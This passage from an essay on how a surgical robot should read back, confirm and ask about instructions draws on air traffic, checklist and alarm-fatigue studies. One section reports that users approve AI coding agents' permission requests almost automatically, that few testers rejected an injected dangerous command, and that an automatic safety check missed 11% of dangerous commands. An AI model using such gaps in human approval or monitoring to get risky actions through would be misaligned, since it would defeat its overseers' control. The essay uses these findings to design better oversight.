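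When the robot reads an instruction back, it should also name the action and the object. Cardosi and colleagues point out that "Roger 250" could refer to a heading, an altitude or a speed, while "Climbing to 250" could only be an altitude. In one incident, a controller told a pilot to turn to heading 270, and the pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270". The controller took both numbers as headings, but the pilot meant altitudes and descended too close to another aircraft. The robot should similarly say "I'll hand you the long curved clamp" instead of just "clamp".

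For high-stakes requests, the robot can add the purpose to its readback. Koczmara and colleagues describe a physician whose order for 40 units of potassium chloride reached the ward as "40 of K". A nurse wrote it down as 40 milligrams of vitamin K. A pharmacist questioned the dose, but stating what the drug was for would probably have exposed the error sooner. A robot could say "long curved clamp, for the renal artery". This takes longer and helps only if the robot has good reason to believe it has the right purpose. If it often guesses wrong, the surgeon will have to correct details that don't affect the choice of clamp.

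If the instruction differs from the usual plan, the robot should stress the difference, for example by saying "Straight this time, not curved". Cardosi and colleagues recommend that controllers do this when they change a runway. Just repeating the instruction may not be enough. In a recording that Chen and colleagues transcribed, a controller told a pilot to cross runway "three one left". The pilot read back "one three left", then made the same mistake after the controller repeated the whole instruction. The pilot got it right only after the controller singled out the runway.

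Showing the chosen object avoids confusion between words that sound alike. The robot can hold its open gripper above the clamp or outline it on a screen that shows the tray. Pointing combined with speech led to the fewest misunderstandings in Satchidanand and colleagues' study of surgical teams. The screen should mark the object the robot's plan will use. If it only displayed the transcript, the surgeon could approve the words "curved clamp" without seeing that the robot had chosen the short one.

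Lennertz and colleagues expect text messages to aircraft to prevent misheard instructions, and pilots can reread them. But a controller can still send the wrong instruction, and a pilot can misread a correct one. If a surgical robot shows its messages on a screen, the surgeon may be unable to look up from the wound to read them, so the robot needs to speak as well, or a nurse needs to check the screen.

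### Waiting for "yes" or carrying on

After a read-back, the robot can wait for approval or start acting. In explicit confirmation, it asks "The long curved clamp?" and waits until the surgeon says yes. In implicit confirmation, it says "Getting the long curved clamp" and proceeds unless the surgeon stops it.

Read-backs in air traffic control mostly work like implicit confirmation, because pilots usually carry on if the controller says nothing. The share of errors left uncorrected therefore roughly indicates how often silence is misleading. Cardosi and colleagues report that controllers corrected 89% of read-back errors en route, 63% in airport towers, 60% in approach control and 50% on the frequencies for taxiing aircraft. Checking read-backs is part of a controller's job, so a surgeon with other tasks might well correct fewer.

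Railway orders in Canada use explicit confirmation. Koczmara and colleagues explain that the traffic controller and the train's engineer both write the order on a standard form. The engineer reads it back, and may follow it only after the controller has checked that the two versions match exactly and given authorization. This takes longer, but the engineer cannot take the controller's silence as permission to move the train.

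The expected-cost rule can help a designer choose. Suppose the robot identifies the right clamp 95% of the time, listening to an announcement has a penalty of 0.2, and answering a question has a penalty of 1. Suppose also that the surgeon stops 60% of wrong actions after an announcement and 95% when the robot waits for an answer. The table gives the expected penalty per request.

| Penalty for a wrong action | Act silently | Announce and proceed | Wait for "yes" |
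|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 2.20 | 1.25 |

With these invented figures, an announcement is worthwhile once the penalty for a wrong action reaches about 7, and waiting for an answer is better once it exceeds about 46. If the robot were right only 80% of the time, waiting would be better above about 11. The calculation leaves out the delay from correcting a wrong choice, and the 95% may be too high if surgeons get used to saying yes automatically. Explicit confirmation would not have prevented the fentanyl error either, because the anesthesiologist would probably have said yes to "fifty-two hundred".

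Implicit confirmation works only if the person has time to object. Before an action that is hard to reverse, the robot should announce what it will do and pause long enough for a reply. When it fetches a clamp, it can speak while its arm moves towards the tray and finish speaking before it closes the gripper. The check then adds little or no delay, and the surgeon can still refuse the clamp when the robot offers it. An incision cannot be undone, so the robot should wait for an explicit answer before cutting.

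### Comparing read-backs by speech recognition

Software could also detect wrong read-backs. Chen and colleagues designed a system for airport towers that transcribes the controller's instruction and the pilot's reply, extracts the meaning of each, and alerts the controller if they differ. Ten retired controllers advised on the design. They liked the idea of delaying the alert to give the controller a chance to correct the error first, but they did not want the system to suggest what to say.

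The software has to identify which differences matter. Controllers at Kennedy Airport in New York asked for a correction in only three of 150 conversations. They accepted read-backs that changed the order of the items or left out the direction of a turn, but objected to a wrong runway, a wrong taxiway and a wrong radio frequency. For the instrument-handing robot, the order of the words "long" and "curved" would not matter, but replacing "curved" with "straight" would.

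Chen and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on 127 hours of air traffic recordings. Its word error rate was 15% for controllers and 32% for pilots, who speak more abruptly and often leave out the verb. It did better with the most important parts. For example, it correctly recognised an entire "hold short" instruction (to wait before a runway or taxiway) 96% of the time for controllers and 88% for pilots. These results date from 2017, and the researchers chose a simple recogniser over more advanced ones, so current systems would probably do better.

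In a test on 220 instructions to hold short of a runway, pilots read back 199 in full. The system would have raised a false alert for 18 of these, or 9%. At that rate, if 1% of read-backs were wrong, 1,000 read-backs would produce about 90 false alerts and at most 10 genuine ones. For the same reason, most of a robot's questions are unneeded when ambiguous instructions are rare.

A robot cannot catch its own hearing errors by comparing its read-back with its transcript. If it misheard "curved" as "straight", both will contain "straight". A second speech recogniser that processes the original audio separately could detect some of these errors, although both recognisers may mishear the same noisy word. Comparing the transcript with the robot's plan would catch a different error, in which the robot heard "curved" correctly but chose a straight clamp.

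### Reporting that the task is done

A correct read-back shows what the robot plans to do, but the robot may then do something else. Prabhakar and colleagues list this among the recurring errors in aviation, where a pilot reads an instruction back correctly and then takes the wrong action. A robot could say "long curved clamp" and then grip the short one beside it.

Alexandrino and colleagues describe a version of closed-loop communication in which the recipient acknowledges the message, confirms having understood it, and later confirms that the task is complete. The three-step version that van Dalen and colleagues describe ends earlier, when the sender verifies that the recipient has understood.

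The robot should base its report on what its sensors detect after the action. It shouldn't say "done" just because its movement program has finished, since the action may still have failed. Before offering the clamp, it can use its camera to identify the instrument in its gripper and compare it with the request. After changing a light, it should report the measured setting, such as "Light at six zero percent".

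Many completed tasks need no spoken report. A surgeon who is holding the right clamp already knows it has been delivered. Speech is more useful when the surgeon cannot see the result, or when the robot has failed, finished only part of the task, or changed the plan. The report should then describe the current situation: "I dropped the long curved clamp. The short curved one is still on the tray."

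Alexandrino and colleagues warn against interrupting an anesthesiologist who is struggling to secure an airway, or a surgeon who is clamping the aorta. At such moments, they advise sharing only information that could change what the team does, such as a sudden deterioration in the patient. A robot should therefore save routine reports for later, but say at once if it cannot deliver an instrument that the surgeon needs now.

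The robot also has to keep track of requests it has not completed, to avoid what Lingard and colleagues call purpose failures. Otherwise, someone else has to notice that nothing has happened. In the Kansas City recordings, controllers had to repeat 5.5% of their instructions because the pilot did not respond promptly. Pilots answered instructions to change frequency in 8 seconds on average, but one took 8 minutes and 20 seconds. A robot can set a time limit for each task and report a delay itself: "Still looking for the long curved clamp."

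Completion reports could also help with counting instruments at the end of an operation, when the team checks that nothing has been left inside the patient. In Prabhakar and colleagues' survey, 86% of respondents thought read-backs would help with counting. A robot could record every instrument it hands over and takes back, and read out any that are missing. The team should still count the instruments themselves, because if the robot mistakes one clamp for another during a handover, its record will contain the same mistake.

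## Settling names, limits and roles before the task

A read-back during an operation takes the surgeon's attention when there may be little to spare. But some of the information the robot needs stays the same throughout the operation, such as what the team calls each clamp and how far "slightly" is. The robot can ask for this before the first incision, when nobody has to stop operating to answer.

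Before the task, the robot should ask only questions that can be answered then. The surgeon can say beforehand what each clamp is called, but may have to see a vessel before choosing a clamp for it. An early answer can also be reused. If the surgeon says "slightly" eight times during the operation, asking once beforehand what it means could replace eight questions.

Asking early also leaves time to fix what the answer reveals, for example by sending for a missing instrument.

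### Briefings in a Canadian hospital

In *Evaluation of a preoperative checklist and team briefing*, Lingard, Regehr and colleagues (2008) tested early conversations of this kind in the general surgery division of a Canadian teaching hospital. Over 13 months, surgeons, nurses and anesthesiologists met before 302 operations and worked through a checklist. *Silence, power and communication in the operating room* describes similar briefings at three Toronto hospitals, which lasted one to three minutes.

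Trained observers, one per operation, watched 86 operations before the briefings began and 86 afterwards. They counted the same four types of failure as Lingard's 2004 study. The average fell from 3.95 failures per operation to 1.31, a drop of two-thirds. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since its plausible range is about 1.9 to 3.4 failures per operation.

In 34% of the briefings, the conversation visibly affected what the team knew or did. For example, someone identified a problem, filled a critical gap in knowledge or made a decision.

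The visibly useful briefings alone are unlikely to explain the whole drop in failures. Each would have had to prevent nearly eight failures (2.64 ÷ 0.34), about twice as many as an average operation had to begin with. Either the other briefings also helped, perhaps by telling people things they would otherwise have asked about later, or something besides the briefings lowered the count.

The drop in unresolved exchanges may have other causes, because the study compared two periods and had no group that went without briefings during the second. The teams may have had easier operations in the second period, or spoken more carefully because they knew about the study. Observers who saw a briefing also knew which period it was, and they had to judge whether an exchange counted as "unresolved", so they may have been more lenient in the second period. But leniency could explain the whole drop only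 if they overlooked two of every three failures. It seems more likely that the briefings helped, but by less than the study reports.

*Evaluation of a preoperative team briefing* (Lingard, Regehr and Cartmill, 2011) later linked briefings to better-timed antibiotics. This supports the earlier result because recording when a drug was given depends less on an observer's opinion.

### The WHO checklist

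The World Health Organization built briefings into its Surgical Safety Checklist, which has 19 items and three pauses: before anesthesia, before the incision, and before the patient leaves the room. At the second pause, team members introduce themselves by name and role, the surgeon describes critical steps, and the nurses confirm that the equipment is sterile and available.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards at eight hospitals in eight countries. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8%.

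None of the hospitals had held formal team briefings before the checklist, which also changed much besides communication. At one hospital in a low- or middle-income country, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the surgical site fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Better-timed antibiotics could explain much of the drop in infections.

At another hospital, in a high-income country, teams already carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients. That figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication may explain the drop, but staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how consistently the teams held their briefings, so their results do not show why complications fell.

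A larger test came from Ontario, where the government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, which performed more than 215,000 operations in those periods. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The plausible range for the change in the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. These results are consistent with a modest benefit, but not with a halving of deaths like the one at the eight hospitals.

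Later reviews have not settled the disagreement. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) examined 25 studies. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them, and deaths in 4 of 18. Only two of the 25 were randomised trials. In the Norwegian trial, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but deaths did not fall significantly. In the Indian trial, deaths fell from 10.0% to 5.7%, but the overall complication rate did not fall significantly.

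Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues (2017), in *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery*, combined 11 studies and found about 25% lower odds of death and 27% lower odds of complications with the checklist. They caution that hospitals that use it routinely may provide better care in general. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three such analyses. All three favoured the checklist, but they received the lowest confidence rating, "critically low", for their methods.

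### Why the results differ

Low risk is one possible reason for the Ontario result, since 61% of the patients went home the same day and few would have died even without the checklist. Haynes and Gawande raise this objection in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, their 2019 debate against Urbach and Dimick. But deaths among Ontario's emergency patients did not fall significantly either, going from 4.51% before the checklist to 4.12% after it. These patients' risk was three times the average at the eight hospitals, so low risk cannot be the whole explanation.

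Hospitals may also differ in how much room they have to improve. De Jager and colleagues found that deaths fell in 75% of the studies from developing countries but did not fall significantly in any study from a developed country. A checklist can do little to improve antibiotic timing where nearly every patient already gets the drug on time.

Surgery has also become safer over time, so a difference between two periods may reflect general improvement rather than the checklist. Haynes and colleagues kept their study to less than a year to limit this problem. Haynes and Gawande cite a Scottish safety programme during which deaths after surgery fell by 39%, with no such fall among patients who had no operation. That makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation, but the programme included more than the checklist. In one British study in de Jager's review, complications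 rose from 21.5% to 26.8% after staff received teamwork training with the checklist, but fell slightly in a comparison group.

Incomplete use is harder to assess. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but the province did not require formal team training. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations, and where the odds of death were lower only for those patients. Completing the checklist may not be the reason, because a team may skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die. Similarly, deaths in South Carolina fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, but not across the state. Haynes and Gawande accept that the hospitals most able to improve may also be the ones that finish such a programme.

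Direct evidence shows that surgical teams tick checklist items without discussing them. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 gynecological operations in Copenhagen with the patients' electronic records. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of the items, but on the video someone spoke about only 47% of them at the right time. Teams paused before the incision in every operation, but typically for only about 42 seconds.

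In the 34 operations that van Dalen and colleagues recorded, the team ticked "introduced by name and role" every time, even though only about one surgeon in four held a proper round of introductions. Afterwards, 41% of staff could name every colleague at the debriefing. *Relationship between operating room teamwork contextual factors and safety checklist* (2016) reports that teams used checklists as intended in just 3% of observed operations.

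Ticking off checklist items without discussing them could therefore explain why a written policy achieves less than a closely supported programme. Nobody recorded what the Ontario teams said, so this does not prove that proper conversations would have saved lives there.

*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a review of 300 studies, found that only 38% described how teams carried out the checklist. Those studies linked the checklist more clearly to better communication, understanding of the case and safety culture than to fewer complications or deaths. Urbach and Dimick also support continuing to use it for the sake of teamwork. A briefing before a robot's task would be worth holding even if it only reduced late and unresolved exchanges.

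### What to settle with the robot

All this evidence comes from human teams. The WHO checklist already covers roles, equipment and critical steps, so a robot's briefing can build on those items. The studies did not test agreed names for clamps, default distances or lists of actions that need confirmation, so the argument for including these is based on the kinds of error they could prevent.

The team and the instrument-handing robot need to agree on five things:

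- **Names:** what the team calls each instrument, and what a short form such as "the clamp" means.
- **Authority:** whose requests the robot follows, and how they address it.
- **Amounts:** how far or how much "slightly" means for each device the robot controls.
- **Confirmation:** which actions always need an explicit yes.
- **Pauses:** when the robot may raise questions about the next stage.

The table gives a sample briefing for a kidney operation, with the four clamps on the tray. The surgeon answers unless otherwise noted.

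| The robot's question | The answer | What happens to the later question |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you call this one?" (outlining the long curved clamp on a screen) | "The renal clamp." | Removes "Which one is the renal clamp?" |
| "If you say only 'clamp', which one do you want?" | "The renal clamp until I've closed the artery. After that, ask me." | Removes "Which clamp?" until the artery is closed |
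| "Whose requests should I follow?" | "Mine and the scrub nurse's, if we say 'robot' first. Anyone can tell you to stop." | Removes "Was that for me?" |
| "Is this 'slightly'?" (moving the camera 10 millimetres to the surgeon's left) | "Half that. And 'left' always means my left." | Removes "How far?" and "Whose left?" |
| "What should I always confirm?" | "Any instrument that isn't the one I asked for." | Removes nothing, and deliberately adds a question before any substitution |
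| "When may I ask about the next stage?" | "When I've exposed the artery, before I clamp it." | Moves "Long or short?" to a planned pause |
| "I see only one long curved clamp. Is there a spare?" | The scrub nurse: "No. I'll ask for one." | Could remove "There is no sterile long curved clamp. Would you like the short one?" |

The robot should finish by reading back the answers that change what it will do, such as "'Slightly' is five millimetres, and 'clamp' means the long curved one until the artery is closed." Otherwise, a mistake in one answer would affect every later request that relied on that answer.

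Most of these questions are deliberately worded so that a simple yes cannot answer them, because the Copenhagen videos suggest how easily staff can complete a checklist without discussing it. "Is everyone clear about the clamps?" would invite a reflexive yes, whereas "What do you call this one?" requires a name. The surgeon can answer the camera question with a yes, but has just seen the movement and doesn't have to imagine 10 millimetres.

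### Keeping the briefing short

The sample briefing might take about a minute, which would more than double the typical 42-second pause in Copenhagen. The robot should therefore go through the tray with the scrub nurse during preparation and leave only the surgeon's preferences for the pause before the incision.

It should also leave out questions that are unlikely to matter. A question is worth asking early if the later questions it is expected to prevent would together be more of a burden than asking it now. If a question during surgery is four times as burdensome as one beforehand, the robot should ask early when it expects to prevent more than one later question in every four operations. Asking which clamp "the clamp" means by default would easily meet this threshold, but asking about a nickname for an instrument that the surgeon uses once a year would not.

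The robot could save more time by remembering each surgeon's answers from earlier operations. Asking "Same as last time?" is quick, but the surgeon may say yes automatically and may not remember what was agreed. It would be safer for the robot to state the one or two stored answers that matter most in this operation and ask what is different today.

### When an agreed default goes wrong

A default makes an ambiguous instruction clear only while both sides remember it. If the surgeon forgets that "clamp" means the long curved one, the robot will bring the wrong instrument. Without the default, it would have asked which clamp the surgeon wanted. To guard against this, the robot can say "long curved clamp" as it reaches for it, as in an ordinary read-back.

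The screen can also show the agreed name beside each clamp. Staff can similarly wear caps that show their names and roles. In a small trial reviewed in *The Impact of Personalised Surgical Caps on Teamwork and Communication* (Giordano, Bosco and colleagues, 2025), 77.8% of staff with labelled caps said they knew everyone's name, compared with 55.0% of those without. Observers counted 16 missed communications with the labels and 20 without, which was not a significant difference. Labels may therefore help people remember names without preventing many missed communications.

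The total movement from repeated default amounts also needs a limit. If the surgeon says "slightly left" six times, the camera will have moved 30 millimetres, even though each step seemed harmless. The team could agree on a total, such as 20 millimetres, beyond which the robot has to check before moving. The robot should also ask whenever a default would take it near the patient or a person's hands, because the team chose the distance before knowing where they would be.

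As with judging how bad each error would be, the surgeon should not decide alone which actions need confirmation. The hospital can set a minimum list that surgeons may add to but not shorten.

Answers can also stop applying when people change places. Møller and colleagues saw staff join operations partway through, and no team repeated any part of the checklist for them. If a second surgeon takes over from the first, the robot should stop assuming that "clamp" means the renal clamp and ask the new surgeon what it means, preferably at the next planned pause. Until then, it should ask which clamp the surgeon wants whenever a request is unclear.

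Human teams can also hold briefings during an operation. Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, studied structured briefings of this kind and report that staff felt better informed and more ready to speak up. A robot could use these briefings to check which clamp comes next, update its defaults and introduce itself to anyone who has just arrived.

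## Keeping questions and confirmations from overloading people

A briefing can settle names and limits in advance, but the robot will still have to ask and confirm some things during the operation. Listening and answering take time, and interrupting the surgeon's work can lead the surgeon to make mistakes in the operation itself. If most of the robot's prompts turn out to be needless, the surgeon also stops paying attention to them.

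People who are asked to confirm too often may stop paying attention, which can cancel the safety gain from asking. A confirmation catches an error only if the person compares it with what they meant. A surgeon who has approved fifty correct announcements may say "yes" to the next one before the robot has finished naming the clamp. If the robot has chosen the wrong clamp, it then acts on the error with apparent permission, and the surgeon has also lost time answering.

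### What interruptions do to people's work

*Impact of Acoustic and Interactive Disruptive Factors during Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Krüger, Ackermann and colleagues, 2020) tested 42 surgeons on a simulator, where they had to pass a ring from one instrument to the other and place it on a peg. When they also had to answer questions, their median time rose from 134 to 165 seconds and their median score fell from 570 to 496. Experienced surgeons coped no better than beginners.

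In a second task, the surgeons wore headphones that played heart-monitor sounds, electronic music and an interview with a football coach. This noise had no significant effect. The comparison between questions and noise is weak because the surgeons did a different task with each. Four of the questions also required the surgeons to look away from the simulator to mark a scale, which a robot's spoken question would not require.

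Interruptions can also lead to serious errors. OSU-Cascades (2012), a campus of Oregon State University, describes a study in which 18 trainee surgeons performed simulated gallbladder removals. Eight made major errors, such as damaging an organ or artery, when researchers distracted them, while only one did so without distractions. Questions caused the most trouble, more than nearby conversations. The distractions were somewhat more frequent than in real operations, and the questions concerned another patient, so a robot's short question about the clamp the surgeon has just requested may well disturb less.

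Nurses giving drugs make more errors when people interrupt them. *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration* (2010) followed 98 nurses in Sydney as they gave 4,271 drugs. They made at least one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, with 25.3% of the drugs they gave without interruption and 38.9% of those they gave with three interruptions. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four. Complicated cases may involve more interruptions and more errors, so the interruptions may not have caused the whole increase.

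Reducing interruptions does not reliably prevent these errors. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a review in which some programmes reduced interruptions but left medication errors largely unchanged. The reviewers warn hospitals against simply limiting interruptions, because patients' care depends on some of them. A designer should therefore start by removing the robot's needless questions, rather than just making it ask as few as possible.

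### Alarms and warnings that people learn to ignore

People can start to dismiss signals when most of them are needless, as has happened with hospital monitors. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* gives a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and cites studies in which more than 80% of alarms required no action. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse described silencing a repeated alarm without checking the patient. Another told of a colleague who missed a sudden fall in blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm.

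Researchers disagree about how quickly this happens. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* reports on 36 nurses filmed at a children's hospital. When a patient had fewer than 30 needless alarms in two hours, the nurses' estimated response time was 2.8 minutes in intensive care and 7.7 minutes on an ordinary ward. After 80 or more, it was 8.5 minutes in intensive care and 15.6 minutes on the ward. The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload.

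A larger study by Bonafide and colleagues did not confirm the link. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), needless alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response times. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* adds that response times rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, and that the researchers suspect long-term exposure matters more than the last two hours. Nurses had evidently not stopped listening altogether, since they reached patients in 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm, against 10.4 minutes for other alarms.

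*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator experiment in which 15 nurses and assistants heard 18 alarms while doing other work. Another 15 heard 11 alarms, because the researchers had removed seven that required no action. The second group dealt with 86.7% of its alarms, compared with 68.9% in the first group, and rated its workload lower, at 52.4 compared with 57.6.

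The higher share may only mean that participants had fewer needless alarms to ignore, since it corresponds to about 12 alarms out of 18 in the first group and 9 or 10 out of 11 in the second. The fall in errors is better evidence. Participants mishandled 9.5% of the alarms they dealt with in the first group and 2.6% in the second.

Even a few prompts a day can wear down attention. Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, had 102 students download phone apps for three weeks and told them to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos. The students saw about five permission warnings each weekday, a third of which listed a dangerous permission. At first they rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% for students whose warnings always looked the same and to 76% for those whose warnings kept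 changing appearance.

### How often people approve software agents' requests

AI agents that run commands on a computer often ask the user's permission first, much as a robot might ask before moving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't show whether users are checking them. To test this, a research vendor working for Anthropic replaced one request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

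Anthropic was promoting an automatic check that replaces most of these requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because more than four in five testers missed the command even early on. Many such requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and people's files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files.

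A hospital should not treat a long run of "yes" answers as evidence that surgeons trust the robot. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, and the same may be true of surgeons.

### One shift with two protocols

Suppose a surgeon gives the robot 200 instructions in a shift, of which 20 are ambiguous. Without any checks, the robot guesses wrong on 10 of the ambiguous ones and mishears 5 of the clear ones, so it makes 15 errors. One instruction in ten calls for a high-risk action, such as a cut, and the robot gets these wrong as often as the rest. On average, then, 1.5 of the 15 errors involve high-risk actions.

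If the robot confirms every instruction and each exchange takes 8 seconds, the surgeon spends 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, on confirmations.

A selective robot asks a question only when it is unsure what an instruction means, and asks for confirmation only when a mistake would be serious. Suppose it receives 200 instructions, 20 of them ambiguous, and its detector flags 85% of the ambiguous ones and 5% of the clear ones. It then asks 26 questions, 9 of them unnecessary. Together with 20 confirmations, these take about 6 minutes.

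The number of errors left depends on attention, the share of wrong confirmations that the surgeon notices. The table assumes the surgeon answers questions correctly, because nobody can answer "Curved or straight?" with a reflexive yes. It also assumes the detector catches no misheard instructions, since the wrong words may look clear.

| Protocol | Time | Attention | Errors left | High-cost errors left |
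|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 min | n/a | 15 | 1.5 |
| Confirm everything | 27 min | 90% | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Confirm everything | 27 min | 50% | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Confirm everything | 27 min | 5% | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| Ask on doubt, confirm high-cost actions | 6 min | 90% | 5.9 | 0.07 |
| Ask on doubt, confirm high-cost actions | 6 min | 50% | 6.2 | 0.33 |
| Ask on doubt, confirm high-cost actions | 6 min | 5% | 6.5 | 0.62 |

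Confirming every instruction leaves fewer errors overall only if the surgeon notices more than about 60% of the wrong confirmations. After 50 requests, Anthropic's testers noticed 5%. At that rate, 27 minutes of confirmations would prevent less than one error. A surgeon would probably notice more, because a clamp is easier to judge than a line of code.

At any given level of attention, the selective protocol leaves fewer than half as many serious errors as confirming everything does, because its questions resolve most of the ambiguous instructions before the confirmation. It is worse at catching ordinary mishearings. If attention stayed at 90% under both protocols, confirming everything would prevent about four more errors, nearly all of them minor, and would take about 35 extra exchanges for each error prevented. The surgeon could catch many of these errors anyway by refusing the wrong clamp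 when the robot offers it.

The advantage also depends on the detector. If it flagged 20% of the clear instructions, as one detector for surgical instructions did, the robot would ask 27 more unneeded questions, and the total time would rise to nearly 10 minutes. Even 46 exchanges may be too many. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 computer alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied on self-reports, and alerts may wear people out faster than questions about their own requests.

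### Grading confirmation by harm and reversibility

A surgical robot can ask for explicit confirmation only before actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo, and adjust a lamp without asking. Before a cut, it could ask the surgeon to name the vessel, so that a habitual "yes" would not be enough. The right level of confirmation can change during an operation. Bringing the wrong clamp is usually easy to correct, but during heavy bleeding the delay may cause harm that can't be undone.

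Software developers have gone furthest with this approach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes screening by risk as the only method claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and found no product that used it. Anthropic's automatic check now does something similar, letting safe commands through and blocking those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers, though the programmer Simon Willison points out that the other 11% would have gone through.

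A surgical robot should therefore not rely on a model alone to identify risky actions. Like the surgeon, the model may add to the hospital's minimum list of actions that need confirmation, but not shorten it. These confirmations should also sound different from routine speech. Nurses respond quickly to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, which suggests that people can stay alert to a rare, serious signal among many trivial ones. Changing the wording each time, as Vance and colleagues changed the look of their warnings, might also hold attention, but the surgeon would have to interpret each new phrase.

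### Waiting for a pause

People respond better to a prompt when they are not in the middle of something else. Slides on the website of USENIX, a computing association, report that people responded markedly better to security messages timed to interfere less with another task. A robot could likewise save a question about the next stage until the surgeon has tied a suture or is waiting for an instrument.

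This only works for questions that can wait. If the surgeon needs a clamp now, a delay of 30 seconds is worse than an interruption. The robot also has to recognise a pause, but a surgeon who is standing still may be concentrating hard. To avoid this problem, the team can agree in the briefing when to pause, or the surgeon can tell the robot when to ask.

A long task also needs checks at the right points. If the person checks only at the end, one early mistake may force the robot to start again, but checking every step is tedious. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a model that places confirmations to minimise the total expected time for checking, finding any mistake, correcting it and redoing the work. Forty-eight people supervising software agents finished tasks 13.5% faster with the model's intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them. A robot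 laying out instruments for the next stage could similarly ask for a check before it starts anything that depends on the layout.

### Grouping questions and remembering answers

Asking people to approve a whole plan takes fewer exchanges than asking about every step, and they may examine a plan more carefully. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference does not show that they are better at spotting dangerous steps in a plan than in individual requests.

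Research on alert fatigue gives another reason for a robot to group only two or three related items, besides the errors people make in checking long messages. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners responded to computer reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. The study compared clinicians and did not vary the reminders experimentally, so patients with more complex illnesses may explain some of the difference.

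Ancker and colleagues' results also support having the robot remember answers. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year, and acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Clinicians seem to have tired more of repeated information than of reminders in general. The defaults agreed in the briefing spare the surgeon repeated questions.

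Reusing a remembered permission is riskier than reusing a remembered name. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that "always allow" options silently widen what the user trusts. A surgeon's approval of one cut, for example, does not cover the next. The robot should therefore ask for permission before each irreversible action.

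### Limiting how often the robot asks

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham et al., 2024) describes a method, RCIP, that limits the average rate of questions and the rate of errors together. With a fixed limit of ten questions per operation, by contrast, a robot that had used all ten would have to guess or refuse the next time it was unsure.

KnowNo, by comparison, limits only the error rate. RCIP works as follows:

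1. The designer sets both limits, for example a wrong choice in at most 15% of tasks and a question in at most 30%.
2. The software tries 10,000 combinations of two settings. One is the cut-off that a possible intention has to reach. The other is the model's "temperature", which makes its probabilities more even or more extreme.
3. It tests each combination on 400 labelled scenarios and keeps those for which a statistical test supports both limits. With 99% probability, every combination it keeps will meet the limits in new scenarios of the same kind.
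4. In use, the robot asks only if the remaining intentions call for different actions. If two readings of an instruction lead to the same clamp, it fetches the clamp.

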